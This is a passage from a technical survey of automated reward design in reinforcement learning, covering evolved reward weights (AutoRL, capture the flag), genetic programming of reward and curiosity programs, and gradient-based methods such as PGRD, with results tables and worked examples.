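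The weights started at random values. The food weight became positive, as expected, and the movement weight became either slightly negative or strongly positive. The positive values surprised Kanagawa and Doya, because rewarding movement can make a creature too active to forage efficiently. A search settles only the weights that affect fitness, and the others drift. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. When the researchers added a food with a fifth of the normal energy, or a poisonous one, the weights for these less important foods were less stable than the weight for normal food.

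### Robot soccer and capture the flag

Reward templates suit team games because wins and goals are too rare to teach an agent much, while a match contains many smaller events that a reward could count. In 2010, Çetin Meriçli and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to generate a reward function for robot soccer.

In 2019 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind did something similar on a much larger scale, in a version of capture the flag built on the video game Quake III Arena. They trained a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other. Each agent had its own weights on game events, such as picking up the flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent, and learned from the weighted sum. The outer loop compared agents only by whether they won. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, the program replaced its neural network and reward weights with copies of the stronger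 agent's, then made small random changes to the reward weights.

Copying the network saves a great deal of computing because agents don't have to be trained from scratch for each candidate reward. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent may win because of its present reward or because of skills learned under earlier ones. The final reward weights also may not work for an untrained agent. The trained agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, but they also had a new kind of memory, so the matches against people do not measure the effect of evolved rewards alone.

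### AutoRL and robot navigation

Companies already had software that tuned the settings of learning algorithms, known as hyperparameters, by running many training jobs in parallel. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues, robotics researchers at Google, used the company's tuning service, Vizier, to tune reward weights in the same way. They called the method AutoRL.

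The robot sensed obstacles with a lidar, a laser range-finder that covered 220 degrees in front of it. Its two tasks were point-to-point navigation, in which it had to reach a goal up to about ten metres away, and path following, in which it had to pass a series of waypoints along a longer route. AutoRL first held the size of the neural networks fixed and searched for the reward whose trained agent did best at the task. It then fixed that reward and searched for the network sizes whose trained agent collected the most of it. Searching for both at once would have made the search space far larger.

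Each phase trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. The first 100 had random weights. After that, Vizier chose new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it towards the better ones. Training 1,000 agents took 32 years of experience, according to Faust and Francis (2019) in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*.

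The searches produced these rewards:

| Feature | Point-to-point | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −0.446 per step | −0.035 per step |
| Distance | −0.333 per metre from the goal | −0.910 per metre from the next waypoint |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning | −0.153 per unit of turning speed | no term |
| Clearance | +0.671 per metre from the nearest obstacle | −4.769 when closer than 0.53 metres to an obstacle |
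| Arrival | +16.081 | no term |

The two rewards handle obstacles differently. In path following, the penalty for a collision equals nearly 1,000 steps of the time penalty. In point-to-point navigation, it is about a quarter of the penalty for one step, so the reward for clearance is probably the main thing keeping the robot away from walls. A designer who looked only at the small collision penalty might expect the robot to be reckless.

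In training, the point-to-point agent scored 0.90 on the task measure, against 0.54 for an agent with a hand-tuned reward. Chiang and colleagues then tested both tasks in three simulated office buildings that the agents had never seen. They report that AutoRL was 26% more successful than other methods at point-to-point navigation and 23% more successful at path following. Those figures compare it with methods that do not use reinforcement learning. Against hand-tuned reinforcement learning the gains were smaller:

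| Task | AutoRL | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point | 89% | 86.5% |
| Path following | 98.7% | 88.3% |

The robots also moved differently, which the success rates don't show. Hand-tuned agents kept switching between forward and reverse, which made them twirl along a longer path, and they could not see obstacles behind them. AutoRL's agents drove forwards smoothly. On a real robot, AutoRL's policies covered about 240 metres in three test runs without a collision. AutoRL had also chosen the network sizes, so some of the improvement may have come from that choice.

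### AutoRL on four simulated bodies

The navigation study had a clear measure of success and a new template. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) tested whether the search could also improve rewards that experts had already tuned. They used four standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant has four legs, Walker is a two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional human figure that must walk or run. In Humanoid Standup, the same figure has to get up from the ground.

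Each task comes with a standard reward that adds up three or four terms. AutoRL kept the terms and searched for new weights between 0 and 1. These are the terms, with the weights it found when the learning algorithm was SAC (soft actor-critic) and the fitness function was distance travelled or, for Standup, height reached:

| Body | Achievement | Effort | Impact | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
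| Ant | forward speed, 0.35 | control cost, 0.16 | contact cost, 0.54 | alive bonus, 0.02 |
| Walker | forward speed, 0.46 | control cost, 0.98 | no term | alive bonus, 0.47 |
| Standup | height over time, 0.21 | squared control cost, 0.96 | squared impact cost, 0.89 | alive bonus, 0.97 |
| Humanoid | forward speed, 0.91 | control cost, 0.99 | impact cost, 0.34 | alive bonus, 0.06 |

The terms have different units, so a weight of 0.99 on effort does not make effort more important than speed. The weights also depended on the learning algorithm. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), another common algorithm, the weights found for Humanoid were 0.19 for speed, 0.49 for effort, 0.84 for impact and 0.05 for survival. This fits Sorg's finding that the best reward depends on the agent. But each set of weights comes from the single best run of a search, and some weights may have drifted, like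 those for poor food in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation.

Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per search on 100 machines, using Gaussian-process bandits to choose the next weights. They compared the results with two baselines. The hand-tuned baseline used the standard reward and default learning settings. The other used Vizier to search for better learning settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor. AutoRL kept the default settings, so comparing it with the second baseline shows whether a fixed amount of computing is better used to tune the reward or the algorithm.

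With SAC, reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning on all four bodies. The gains were small on the simpler bodies, but on Humanoid the score was 489% higher, meaning the agent travelled almost six times as far. With PPO, reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or Standup. Both kinds of tuning beat the hand-tuned baseline in every case.

The 489% figure probably overstates the general advantage of reward search, because the fitness function here counts only distance. The standard weights balance speed against effort, impact and survival. Reward search could shift that balance towards distance, while hyperparameter search could change only the learning settings. A second set of experiments avoids this problem by using the total standard reward as the fitness function. Reward search again outperformed hyperparameter search on the same bodies as before,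 so an agent can collect more of the standard reward by training on different weights.

The fitness function also has to distinguish between candidate rewards. For Standup, Faust and colleagues therefore used the figure's height instead of whether it stood up, at about 1.4 metres. Few agents ever got that high, and many stalled at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or to rise onto one knee. A pass-or-fail measure would have scored all of the stalled agents zero, leaving the outer loop no basis for choosing between their rewards. A sparse reward causes the same problem for an agent choosing between actions. Navigation could use a pass-or-fail measure because some goals were close and easy to reach.

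The agents selected for height rose steadily but still got no further than a crouch. Only a search that used the standard reward as its fitness function produced an agent that stood fully upright, and that agent kept falling over and getting up again.

### What the search cannot add

Faust and colleagues observe that a humanoid can travel by rolling or while flailing its arms, and that practitioners deal with this by adding terms, such as one for how upright the torso is. Their Humanoid template has no such term. The search can raise the penalty for effort to discourage flailing, but that penalty applies equally to useful leg movements. If no mixture of speed, effort, impact and survival produces an upright run, a longer search will not help, and someone has to notice the problem, work out which feature is missing and add it to the formula.

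Changing the weights in a reward formula can sometimes fix a behavior that the formula has no term for. The path-following template has no term for turning or driving backwards, but reweighting its existing features was enough to stop AutoRL's agents from twirling.

In the same study, however, agents learned to follow paths well only after Chiang and colleagues added two numbers to the search, the spacing of the waypoints and how close the robot must come for a waypoint to count. The researchers had noticed while tuning by hand that path following is sensitive to both. AutoRL settled on waypoints 1.82 metres apart and a radius of 0.37 metres, values the researchers think suited what this particular robot could manage with its noisy sensors. A drawback was that the fitness function was the share of waypoints reached, and the search could now alter what counted as reaching one.

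A weighted sum also fixes how the features combine. How much each feature adds does not depend on the others, so a sum of speed and clearance cannot penalise speed only near a wall. A sum of hunger and thirst likewise cannot express the best reward for Hungry Thirsty, in which thirst lowers the reward when the agent is hungry and raises it when the agent is not. A table with a separate number for every combination of conditions can represent such a reward, but it doubles in size with each new yes-or-no feature. To represent the same reward with a weighted sum, the designer would have to suspect beforehand that the combination mattered and add a term for being hungry and thirsty at the same time.

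## Evolving reward functions as programs

Genetic programming is a search that can rewrite the reward formula itself, so the designer does not need to suspect in advance that hunger and thirst matter in combination. It works like the genetic algorithm that bred pairs of weights for the parcel robot, but its population consists of programs, and it can change any part of them. A reward program can be one line of arithmetic or a longer piece of code, as long as it outputs a number at each step.

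### How evolution edits a formula

The designer first chooses the primitives, the parts from which the computer builds programs. Some primitives are inputs, such as the agent's speed, and some are constants. The rest are operators that combine them, such as addition or "the larger of the two". In Hungry Thirsty, let h be 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 when it is not, and let t do the same for thirst. With these inputs, some constants and basic arithmetic, the computer might generate this program at random:

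(1 − h) − t

The computer stores the program as an expression tree. In 1 − h − t, the second subtraction is the root, with 1 − h on one branch and t on the other. Every branch is a complete formula, so the computer can swap it for another formula and still have a program that runs. Programmers usually replace division with a version that can handle a zero divisor, so that dividing by zero doesn't stop the program.

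This program's penalty for thirst is as large as its reward for a step without hunger, so an agent trained on it would probably spend too much time at the water. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one. If it replaces t with 0.05 × t, the program becomes:

(1 − h) − 0.05 × t

Crossover exchanges branches between two parents. Suppose the other parent is 0.2 + h × t, a hopeless reward that is highest when the agent is both hungry and thirsty. If the t in the first program and the h × t in the second change places, the children are:

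(1 − h) − 0.05 × (h × t)

0.2 + t

The second child rewards thirst, and its agents will score badly. The first penalises thirst only when the agent is also hungry:

| Condition | Original program | After mutation | After crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No weighted sum of h and t can produce the last column. Crossover took the necessary combination from a program that was useless as a whole. The improvement would be barely noticeable in Hungry Thirsty, because the agent is rarely thirsty without being hungry, but such a combination could matter a great deal in other problems.

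A common way to choose parents is tournament selection, in which the computer draws a few programs at random, perhaps five, and lets the fittest reproduce. Many searches also copy the best programs into the next generation unchanged, so a bad edit cannot destroy them.

### Evolved rewards in Hungry Thirsty

Niekum (2010), supervised by Barto and Spector, applied genetic programming to Hungry Thirsty in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The search used PushGP, which Spector had helped develop. PushGP evolves sequences of instructions that work on a stack, a pile of values in which instructions can use only the top ones. The first program above would be written "1, h, subtract, t, subtract". The first two instructions put 1 and h on the stack, the third replaces them with 1 − h, and the last two subtract t. The computer skips any instruction for which the stack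 holds too few values, so every sequence runs, no matter how evolution has cut and rejoined it.

The full Push language also has loops, conditions and ways for a program to alter its own code, so it can express any computable function. The reward experiments seem to have used much less of it. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used only instructions for decimal numbers. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, describes this as much like the ordinary evolution of expression trees. The evolved program's output was added to the task's usual reward.

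Niekum scored each reward by the agent's fitness across different placements of food and water. When hunger and thirst were the only inputs, the best evolved reward beat the best one that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search. Two yes-or-no inputs can distinguish only four conditions, so any such program is equivalent to a table of four numbers, the same form of reward that the exhaustive search covered. Niekum attributes the gain to finer numbers, since evolution was not confined to a short list of allowed values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of searching over the structure of a reward.

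Niekum next added the agent's horizontal and vertical position as inputs, and evolution found a slightly better reward than it had with hunger and thirst alone. A table for all four inputs would need 144 numbers, one for each combination of hunger, thirst and square, which is far too many for exhaustive search. The larger space slowed evolution at first, but the search with four inputs overtook the search with two at about the tenth generation. Position may have helped because food and water, though they move between lifetimes, always lie in corners.

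Niekum then added irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Two of these would make a table 25 times as large, and four would make it 625 times as large, but evolution slowed only a little. A formula can ignore an input by leaving it out. Random noise is probably the easiest kind of irrelevant input to ignore, though, and an input that often accompanies success without causing it would be a harder test.

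In their longer paper, Niekum and colleagues write that reward search might be especially useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when its environment changes during its life, or when its life is short. In an unchanging Hungry Thirsty world, evolved rewards gave a statistically significant but apparently slight improvement. The gains were larger when the environment changed or the agents had short lives. These results agree with the earlier experiments on optimal rewards, in which an agent with enough time in a stable world could learn from the designer's own measure.

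Other researchers tried the method on similarly small problems. In *Evolutionary approach of reward function for reinforcement learning using genetic programming*, Sumino, Mutoh and Kato (2011) evolved a reward for finding routes through a world of tiles. It produced better behaviour than a reward they had built by hand.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent has learned

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also gave their reward programs inputs from the agent's own record of learning, such as how often it had visited a state, its estimate of an action's value, and its perceived distance to a likely goal. A reward that depends only on hunger, thirst and position cannot take this experience into account. The agents hunted prey in small grid worlds where they could not perceive everything they needed, and fitness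 was the number of prey they caught.

Sequeira and colleagues then examined the best evolved programs and reduced them to five signals:

- Fitness is the task reward the agent expects from an action.
- Value is the long-term return it expects from that action.
- Advantage is how good the action is compared with the best one available.
- Predictability is the probability of the state that followed the action.
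- Novelty is a measure, with a negative sign, of how new a state is to the agent.

Weighted sums of these signals could reconstruct the evolved rewards with similar fitness. In effect, genetic programming had discovered features for a reward template. Sequeira and colleagues tested that template in larger worlds based on Pac-Man, with randomly sampled weights. The resulting rewards guided agents better than the task reward did, so the signals were useful outside the worlds where they evolved.

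The paper's title refers to appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that emotions arise when a person evaluates a situation, for example by how new or how pleasant it is. The evolved signals resemble some of these evaluations. Sequeira and colleagues did not use the theories to guide the search and made the comparison with human appraisal only afterwards. The resemblance is still weak evidence about emotion, because they supplied visit counts and value estimates as inputs, and most reinforcement learning algorithms calculate such quantities anyway.

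In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that compute curiosity, an intrinsic reward that draws an agent towards unfamiliar situations. These programs themselves learn while the agent learns. Random network distillation, an existing hand-designed curiosity reward, is one example. It feeds each new state to two neural networks with random starting weights. One network never changes, and the other trains to copy its output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. In familiar states the copy is accurate and the reward is small, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

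The primitives in this search included neural networks, training targets for them, memory buffers and a way to look up similar past states. Each operation accepted only certain types of value, such as a state, an action or a number. The architecture of a network that took a state as input depended on the environment, so the same program could run on camera images in one environment and on a robot's joint angles in another.

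Alet and colleagues allowed at most seven operations per program. They removed duplicates, which they detected by running pairs of programs on the same made-up data. They also removed programs whose networks could reach their training target while ignoring the input. This left about 52,000 programs. Adding or removing one operation can change a program's behaviour drastically, which makes the space of programs hard to search. They relied on rejecting bad programs with little computation, rather than on mutation or crossover.

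The researchers scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited in a small grid world. They chose which programs to test next by predicting each one's score from the scores of the ten most similar programs already tested, counting programs as similar if they used the same operations about equally often. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, but they led to good programs being tested earlier. The researchers also stopped training any agent that fell clearly behind the leaders. The search tested 26,000 programs, half of the total, using 13 GPU-days of computation spread over 32 GPUs. Only about 0.5% of programs stood out.

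The winning program used just five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that followed. It then compares the network's predictions for the states before and after each step, and gives a high reward when they differ. The network in effect learns to imitate the agent's policy, so the agent earns the most reward by moving between places where it acts differently. Alet and colleagues called the program FAST, for Fast Action-Space Transition. As far as they know, nobody had proposed it before, and they suspect it looked too simple to work. Thirteen of the 16 best programs were variants of it.

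A second search covered 2,500 formulas for combining curiosity with the task reward. It used a simulated lunar landing and picked this formula:

R = [(1 + i − p) × i + p × r] / (1 + i)

Here i is the curiosity reward, r is the task reward, and p is the proportion of the agent's life that has passed. When i is small, the result is close to (1 − p) × i + p × r. The agent is therefore rewarded only for curiosity at first and gradually more for the task, a schedule that a person might well have written.

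Finally, Alet and colleagues moved the 16 best programs to two simulated robots, Ant and the one-legged Hopper. These are the confidence intervals for average reward per episode:

| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Program search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published designs by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

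The programs found by search did about as well as the published ones, although the search used only a grid world where an agent's life lasted 2,500 steps, compared with 500,000 on the robots. Each program had only two trials, and the search was helped by a language that could already express several of the best published designs. Even so, FAST was a new reward that transferred to very different bodies, which none of the weight searches in the previous section had attempted.

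### What the evolved formulas compute

A common argument for reward programs is that people can read them. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues make this argument in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where they contrast their formulas with a curiosity module with 5,634 parameters. They evolved expression trees with at most three layers of operations, using 17 operators that included arithmetic, sines and cosines, comparisons and a simple "if".

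Sheikh and colleagues print an example, a reward program with 22 operations from the end of training on PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter must avoid the floor, the ceiling and a series of blocks. They write that the program "appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables", but they do not call it interpretable.

Working through the code gives a different answer. The helicopter's position never affects the reward, which is 0 on every step if the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, as is usual. The last step returns the smaller of the action divided by 10 and a value z, which is 1 if two intermediate results are exactly equal and 0 otherwise. The first result is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0. The second is either at least 0.1 or the square of the action, so the two can be equal only if both are 0, which requires the action to be 0. If the action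 is 0, the reward is the smaller of 0 and z, which is 0. If the action is positive, z is 0 and so is the reward.

The printed program may contain an error or come from an agent that did badly. But Sheikh and colleagues also select the best of many policies, so some agents could have done well despite a useless reward. Either way, researchers can draw the wrong conclusions from a formula they evolved, even when it is short enough to read.

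Their experimental design also makes it hard to judge the value of the rewards. On the MuJoCo robots, they divided a population of 50 policies into two groups. One group learned from symbolic rewards, while the other evolved its neural networks directly, using only the total score at the end of each episode. The first group could also learn from the experience of the second. Together, the two groups beat direct evolution alone on three of the four robots, but symbolic rewards alone produced no effective policies on any of them. On the simple games PixelCopter and Catcher, symbolic rewards alone were enough to reach the maximum score.

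In simulated football, the mixed population did as well as an established algorithm, IMPALA, when the goal was empty, and somewhat worse when three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, though IMPALA had the advantage of frequent rewards for moving the ball towards the goal. Sheikh and colleagues also report beating a curiosity method on nearly every task. This result is less impressive on MuJoCo, where the curiosity method learned nothing useful even with the standard dense rewards. That method was built on SAC, which usually learns these tasks from those rewards alone. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that their own method needs more experience than SAC does.

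A later formula is easier to explain. Gulčíková (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, evolved shaping rewards for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The inputs were the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω. The fitness function counted the reward that agents collected during a short training run and subtracted a penalty if the shaping reward was nearly constant, which would have counted heavily against the PixelCopter program. One evolved formula was:

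θ × ((θ − ω) − ω) = θ² − 2θω

When the pole is swinging back towards vertical, θ and ω have opposite signs, so −2θω is positive. This term is the rate at which θ² is falling. The formula therefore rewards the agent mainly for reducing the square of the tilt, much as potential-based shaping would if the potential of each state were −θ². The remaining term, θ², wrongly rewards tilt, but it can't do much harm. An episode ends when the tilt reaches about 0.21 radians, so this term stays below 0.044, while the task itself gives a reward of 1 per step.

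Gulčíková reports that PPO agents with evolved shaping learned the task within 20,000 steps, about 15 times faster than without shaping. The formula above also worked on seven versions of the task with different gravity or a different cart or pole. Agents trained from scratch on each version, and those without shaping failed to learn at all on two of them. This transfer makes sense because a pole swinging back towards vertical is a good sign regardless of its weight.

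The speed-up does not account for the training steps used in the search. One set of ten evolutionary runs trained agents on 75,000 candidate reward functions for 100,000 steps each, or 7.5 billion steps in all. If each later training run saves about 280,000 steps, it would take about 27,000 such runs to make up for the steps used in the search.

It is also unclear how much evolution itself contributed. Gulčíková generated 75,000 random formulas without evolving them and kept the best. With PPO, agents trained on that formula learned quickly but sometimes lost the skill later, while agents trained on the evolved formula stayed stable. With DQN, another common learning algorithm, random, evolved and hand-written shaping worked about equally well. Within a fixed budget, evolution did better with 500 formulas over 15 generations than with 250 over 30, which suggests that trying more formulas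 was more useful than refining fewer of them for longer.

### Why the searches stayed small

Mutation and crossover ignore what the variables mean. A person who sees an input called "distance to floor" will guess that a helicopter should keep it above zero. The search treats it only as a number, so nothing favors comparing it with the height of the next block over adding it to the speed. The CartPole formula subtracts an angular velocity from an angle, mixing units in a way that few engineers would. Ignoring meaning helped in that case, but it also makes most random edits useless. The types used by Alet and colleagues rule out some meaningless combinations, such as adding a state to an action, but not combinations of two plain numbers that measure different things.

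Fitness gives little guidance about which edits to keep. Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, in *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, note that genetic programming by default guides its search with the same score that measures a program's success, and that this assumes a good measure of success is also a good guide for the search. That assumption can fail. In the earlier example, the parent 0.2 + h × t contained the right branch, but its agents would have scored near the bottom, and selection would probably have removed it before it could pass that branch on.

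Programs also tend to grow during evolution, which is called bloat. A branch that has no effect on the output does no harm, and it can protect a program because mutations there change nothing. Researchers set size limits to control bloat, but a limit loose enough for complex rewards also allows a lot of useless code. Gulčíková used the traditional maximum depth of 17, which gives a tree room for tens of thousands of inputs and constants. Sheikh and colleagues set a much tighter limit and still evolved a program in which almost none of the 22 operations mattered.

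Most of the searches took place in grid worlds or simple games because testing each candidate reward meant training an agent. A traditional run of genetic programming evaluates 1,000 programs in each of 51 generations. When the task is to fit a curve, each evaluation takes a fraction of a second. But at the rate of AutoRL's navigation search, training agents on 51,000 candidate rewards would take more than 1,600 years of simulated experience. Alet and colleagues avoided much of this training by searching in a grid world and moving only the best programs to harder environments. This works for curiosity, since exploring is useful almost everywhere, but a grid world cannot test a reward for getting a humanoid to its feet.

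## Learning a reward function by gradient ascent

A search that mutates reward programs or samples new weights gets one number from each trained agent, its fitness, which does not show how to change the reward. The reward affects fitness through the agent's behaviour. If a small change in the reward produces a small, calculable change in behaviour, a program with access to the agent's inner workings can calculate how fitness depends on every number in the reward at once, and adjust them all in the direction that raises fitness. This method, called gradient ascent, can run while the agent is acting, so a single agent's lifetime may be enough to improve the reward.

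In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which they believed was the first algorithm to learn a reward function by gradient ascent within an agent's lifetime. They built it for agents that plan.

### PGRD step by step

Before every action, the agent uses a model of the world to look d steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of features:

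R(i, o, a) = θ·φ(i, o, a) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Here o is what the agent observes, a is an action, and i is the agent's memory, such as how long ago it visited each square. The memory stays fixed while the agent plans, so the formulas below leave it out. The planner calculates the value of each action recursively:

Q⁰(o, a) = R(o, a)

Qᵈ(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b)

T(o′ | o, a) is the model's probability that observation o′ follows o and a, the sum runs over all possible o′, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. At depth 0, the agent ignores its model and compares immediate rewards.

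If the agent always took the action with the highest value, there would be no useful gradient. A tiny change in θ would usually leave the same action on top, so behaviour would stay the same until it suddenly switched. PGRD's agent therefore chooses at random, with probabilities given by the soft-max rule:

μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

The larger τ is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. Now any small change in θ shifts the probabilities a little:

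∇μ(a) / μ(a) = τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)]

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight in θ. The bracket compares action a with the average over all the actions the agent might have taken. To find the slopes of Q, the program runs a second recursion that looks much like planning:

∇Q⁰(o, a) = φ(o, a)

∇Qᵈ(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b*)

Here b* is the best action at o′. ∇Q is the discounted amount of each feature the agent expects to meet if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The program can calculate Q and ∇Q together, and Sorg notes that the extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

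After each action, the designer's measure gives a number r for that step, and PGRD makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

The list z is a fading record of how each weight contributed to recent actions, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how fast it fades. When r is high, the second update strengthens the weights that led to those actions. The step size is α, and λ pulls the weights towards zero to keep them from growing without limit.

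Suppose a bird in a corridor plans at depth 0, and a worm lies three steps to its right. The reward has one feature, which is 1 for a step to the right and 0 for a step to the left. Let θ start at 0, with τ = 1, β = 0.9, α = 0.1 and λ = 0. The bird moves right or left with equal probability, so each step to the right adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to z. If it goes right three times, z rises to 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.355. The bird eats the worm, r is 1, and θ becomes 0.1355. The probability of a step to the right is now 53.4%.

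PGRD needs only the values of r, not a formula for the fitness function. It specifies a policy indirectly, through a reward that the planner turns into a policy. At planning depth 0, the agent doesn't plan with the reward, so the reward is just a score for each action, and PGRD is identical to OLPOMDP, an older algorithm that adjusts a policy directly.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

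Sorg and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, PGRD's weights approach the stable equilibrium points of this equation:

dθ/dt = ∇̃U(θ) − λθ

U(θ) is the average fitness per step in the long run, and ∇̃U is PGRD's estimate of its gradient, which is close to the true one when β is close to 1. The proof assumes finite sets of states, observations and actions, a fixed model and a fixed planning depth. It also requires these conditions:

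- The slopes of the reward are bounded.
- For every θ, the world and the agent's memory settle into one long-run pattern, regardless of where the agent starts.
- The agent never reaches a point where its policy has no gradient, as can happen when two plans tie exactly.
- λ is positive, and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

The equilibrium is typically a local optimum, so a better reward may exist. The theorem does not strictly cover the paper's experiments, which used a constant step size and set λ to 0.

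A further theorem concerns agents with a wrong model. Suppose the reward has a separate weight for every pair of observation and action, and C(o, a) is any set of action scores the designer would like the planner to end up with. An agent with unlimited planning depth arrives at exactly those scores if its reward is:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, b)

The second term removes in advance whatever the planner will add by looking ahead, however wrong its model T is. A good enough reward can therefore cancel any error in the model, but the theorem does not cover how long PGRD will take to find such a reward.

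### Foraging and Acrobot

The first three experiments used the three-corridor worm world from the work on bounded agents, except that moves failed 10% of the time and the agent could usually see the worm. Food was never more than six steps away, so an agent that planned six steps ahead did not need a special reward. All agents except those given a wrong model started with the designer's reward, and the comparison agents kept it.

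In the first experiment, the agents learned a correct model as they went along. Within 5,000 steps, those that planned fewer than six steps ahead did significantly better with PGRD than without it, averaged over 130 runs. When the reward had 324 weights, one for each combination of observation and action, the search space contained the best reward, and agents at every depth approached the best possible rate of eating. A smaller set of features, based on how recently the agent had visited each place, was quicker to search and worked faster at depths 3 to 5. However, it left out the best reward, and performance levelled off too low at depths below 3.

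The second experiment gave the agents a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. As the theorem suggests, agents at every depth eventually reached the best rate, but learning took more than ten times as long. Planning slowed learning here. The agent that ignored its model learned fastest, because the others first had to find a reward that cancelled their model's mistakes.

In the third experiment, the agents could again see a worm only when they were on its square, and their model was built as if they could see everything. Having a separate weight for each observation and action did not help, because the right move depended on where the agent had already looked. The recency features contained that information, and with them PGRD improved the agents at every depth, though only slightly at depth 0.

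PGRD also helped in Acrobot, the swinging-arm problem. The agents had a perfect model but could not plan fully because the range of positions was continuous. Over 80 runs, the agent that planned six steps ahead and adapted its reward did best, followed by the agent that adapted its reward without planning. Agents that kept the designer's reward did worst.

These results understate how much experience PGRD needed. The reward improved within a single lifetime, but Sorg and colleagues used many lifetimes to find settings that made this possible. They chose the best α and β separately for each depth, from six values of β and a wide range of α.

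### Reward bonuses for Atari games

PGRD used features designed by people who knew the problem. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced those features with a neural network that took the last four screens of an Atari game as input and produced a bonus for each possible action. The agent added this bonus to the change in the game's score.

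The agent planned with UCT, a method that samples many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. It sampled 100 continuations, each 100 frames long, using the game emulator as its model. Training changed only the bonus, not the planner.

The original PGRD failed with this network because its gradient estimates varied so much that the network's weights diverged. Guo and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the running average of r from each new value, so that the program strengthened the weights behind an action only when r was above its average.

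They trained the bonus for up to 5,000 games or a million steps and then tested it on 20 more games. It significantly improved the score in 18 of 25 games. The network made each decision slower, 300 milliseconds instead of 200, so they also tested two agents without a bonus that used the extra time to search twice as deep or to sample twice as many continuations. In 15 of those 18 games, the bonus beat both. These games show the range of results:

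| Game | Score reward only | With learned bonus | Better of deeper and wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |

The comparison gave all the agents the same time per decision but not the same practice beforehand. As in the Othello experiment, the agents with adapted rewards carried over what they had learned from thousands of games, while the others started each game without any earlier learning.

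Some of the bonuses made sense. In Q\*bert, a character that moves off the pyramid falls for many frames before losing a life, and the score does not change during the fall. The network gave moves over the edge a negative bonus and the alternatives positive ones. In Ms. Pacman, the network penalised moves towards an enemy.

### Differentiating through learning

A planning agent turns its reward into behaviour immediately, but a learning agent's reward changes its policy gradually, and each change affects what the agent experiences next. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated the gradient through this whole process. They ran an agent for a full lifetime with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and recorded every step. Their program then worked backwards from the last step to the first, tracing how each reward had affected later value estimates and choices,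 and finally fitness.

In Hungry Thirsty, gradient ascent took more than 100 lives and some minutes of computing to learn a reward that did almost as well as the one Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search. In Boxes, 30 lives were enough. Agents using the learned reward had a total fitness of 13,833 in tests, against 13,374 with the reward from exhaustive search and 11,847 with a simple reward based on fitness. The comparison slightly favours the gradient method, because Singh and colleagues had chosen their reward for a Q-learning agent. The learned reward's high total also came from very fast learning in some layouts of the boxes, which outweighed poor learning in others.

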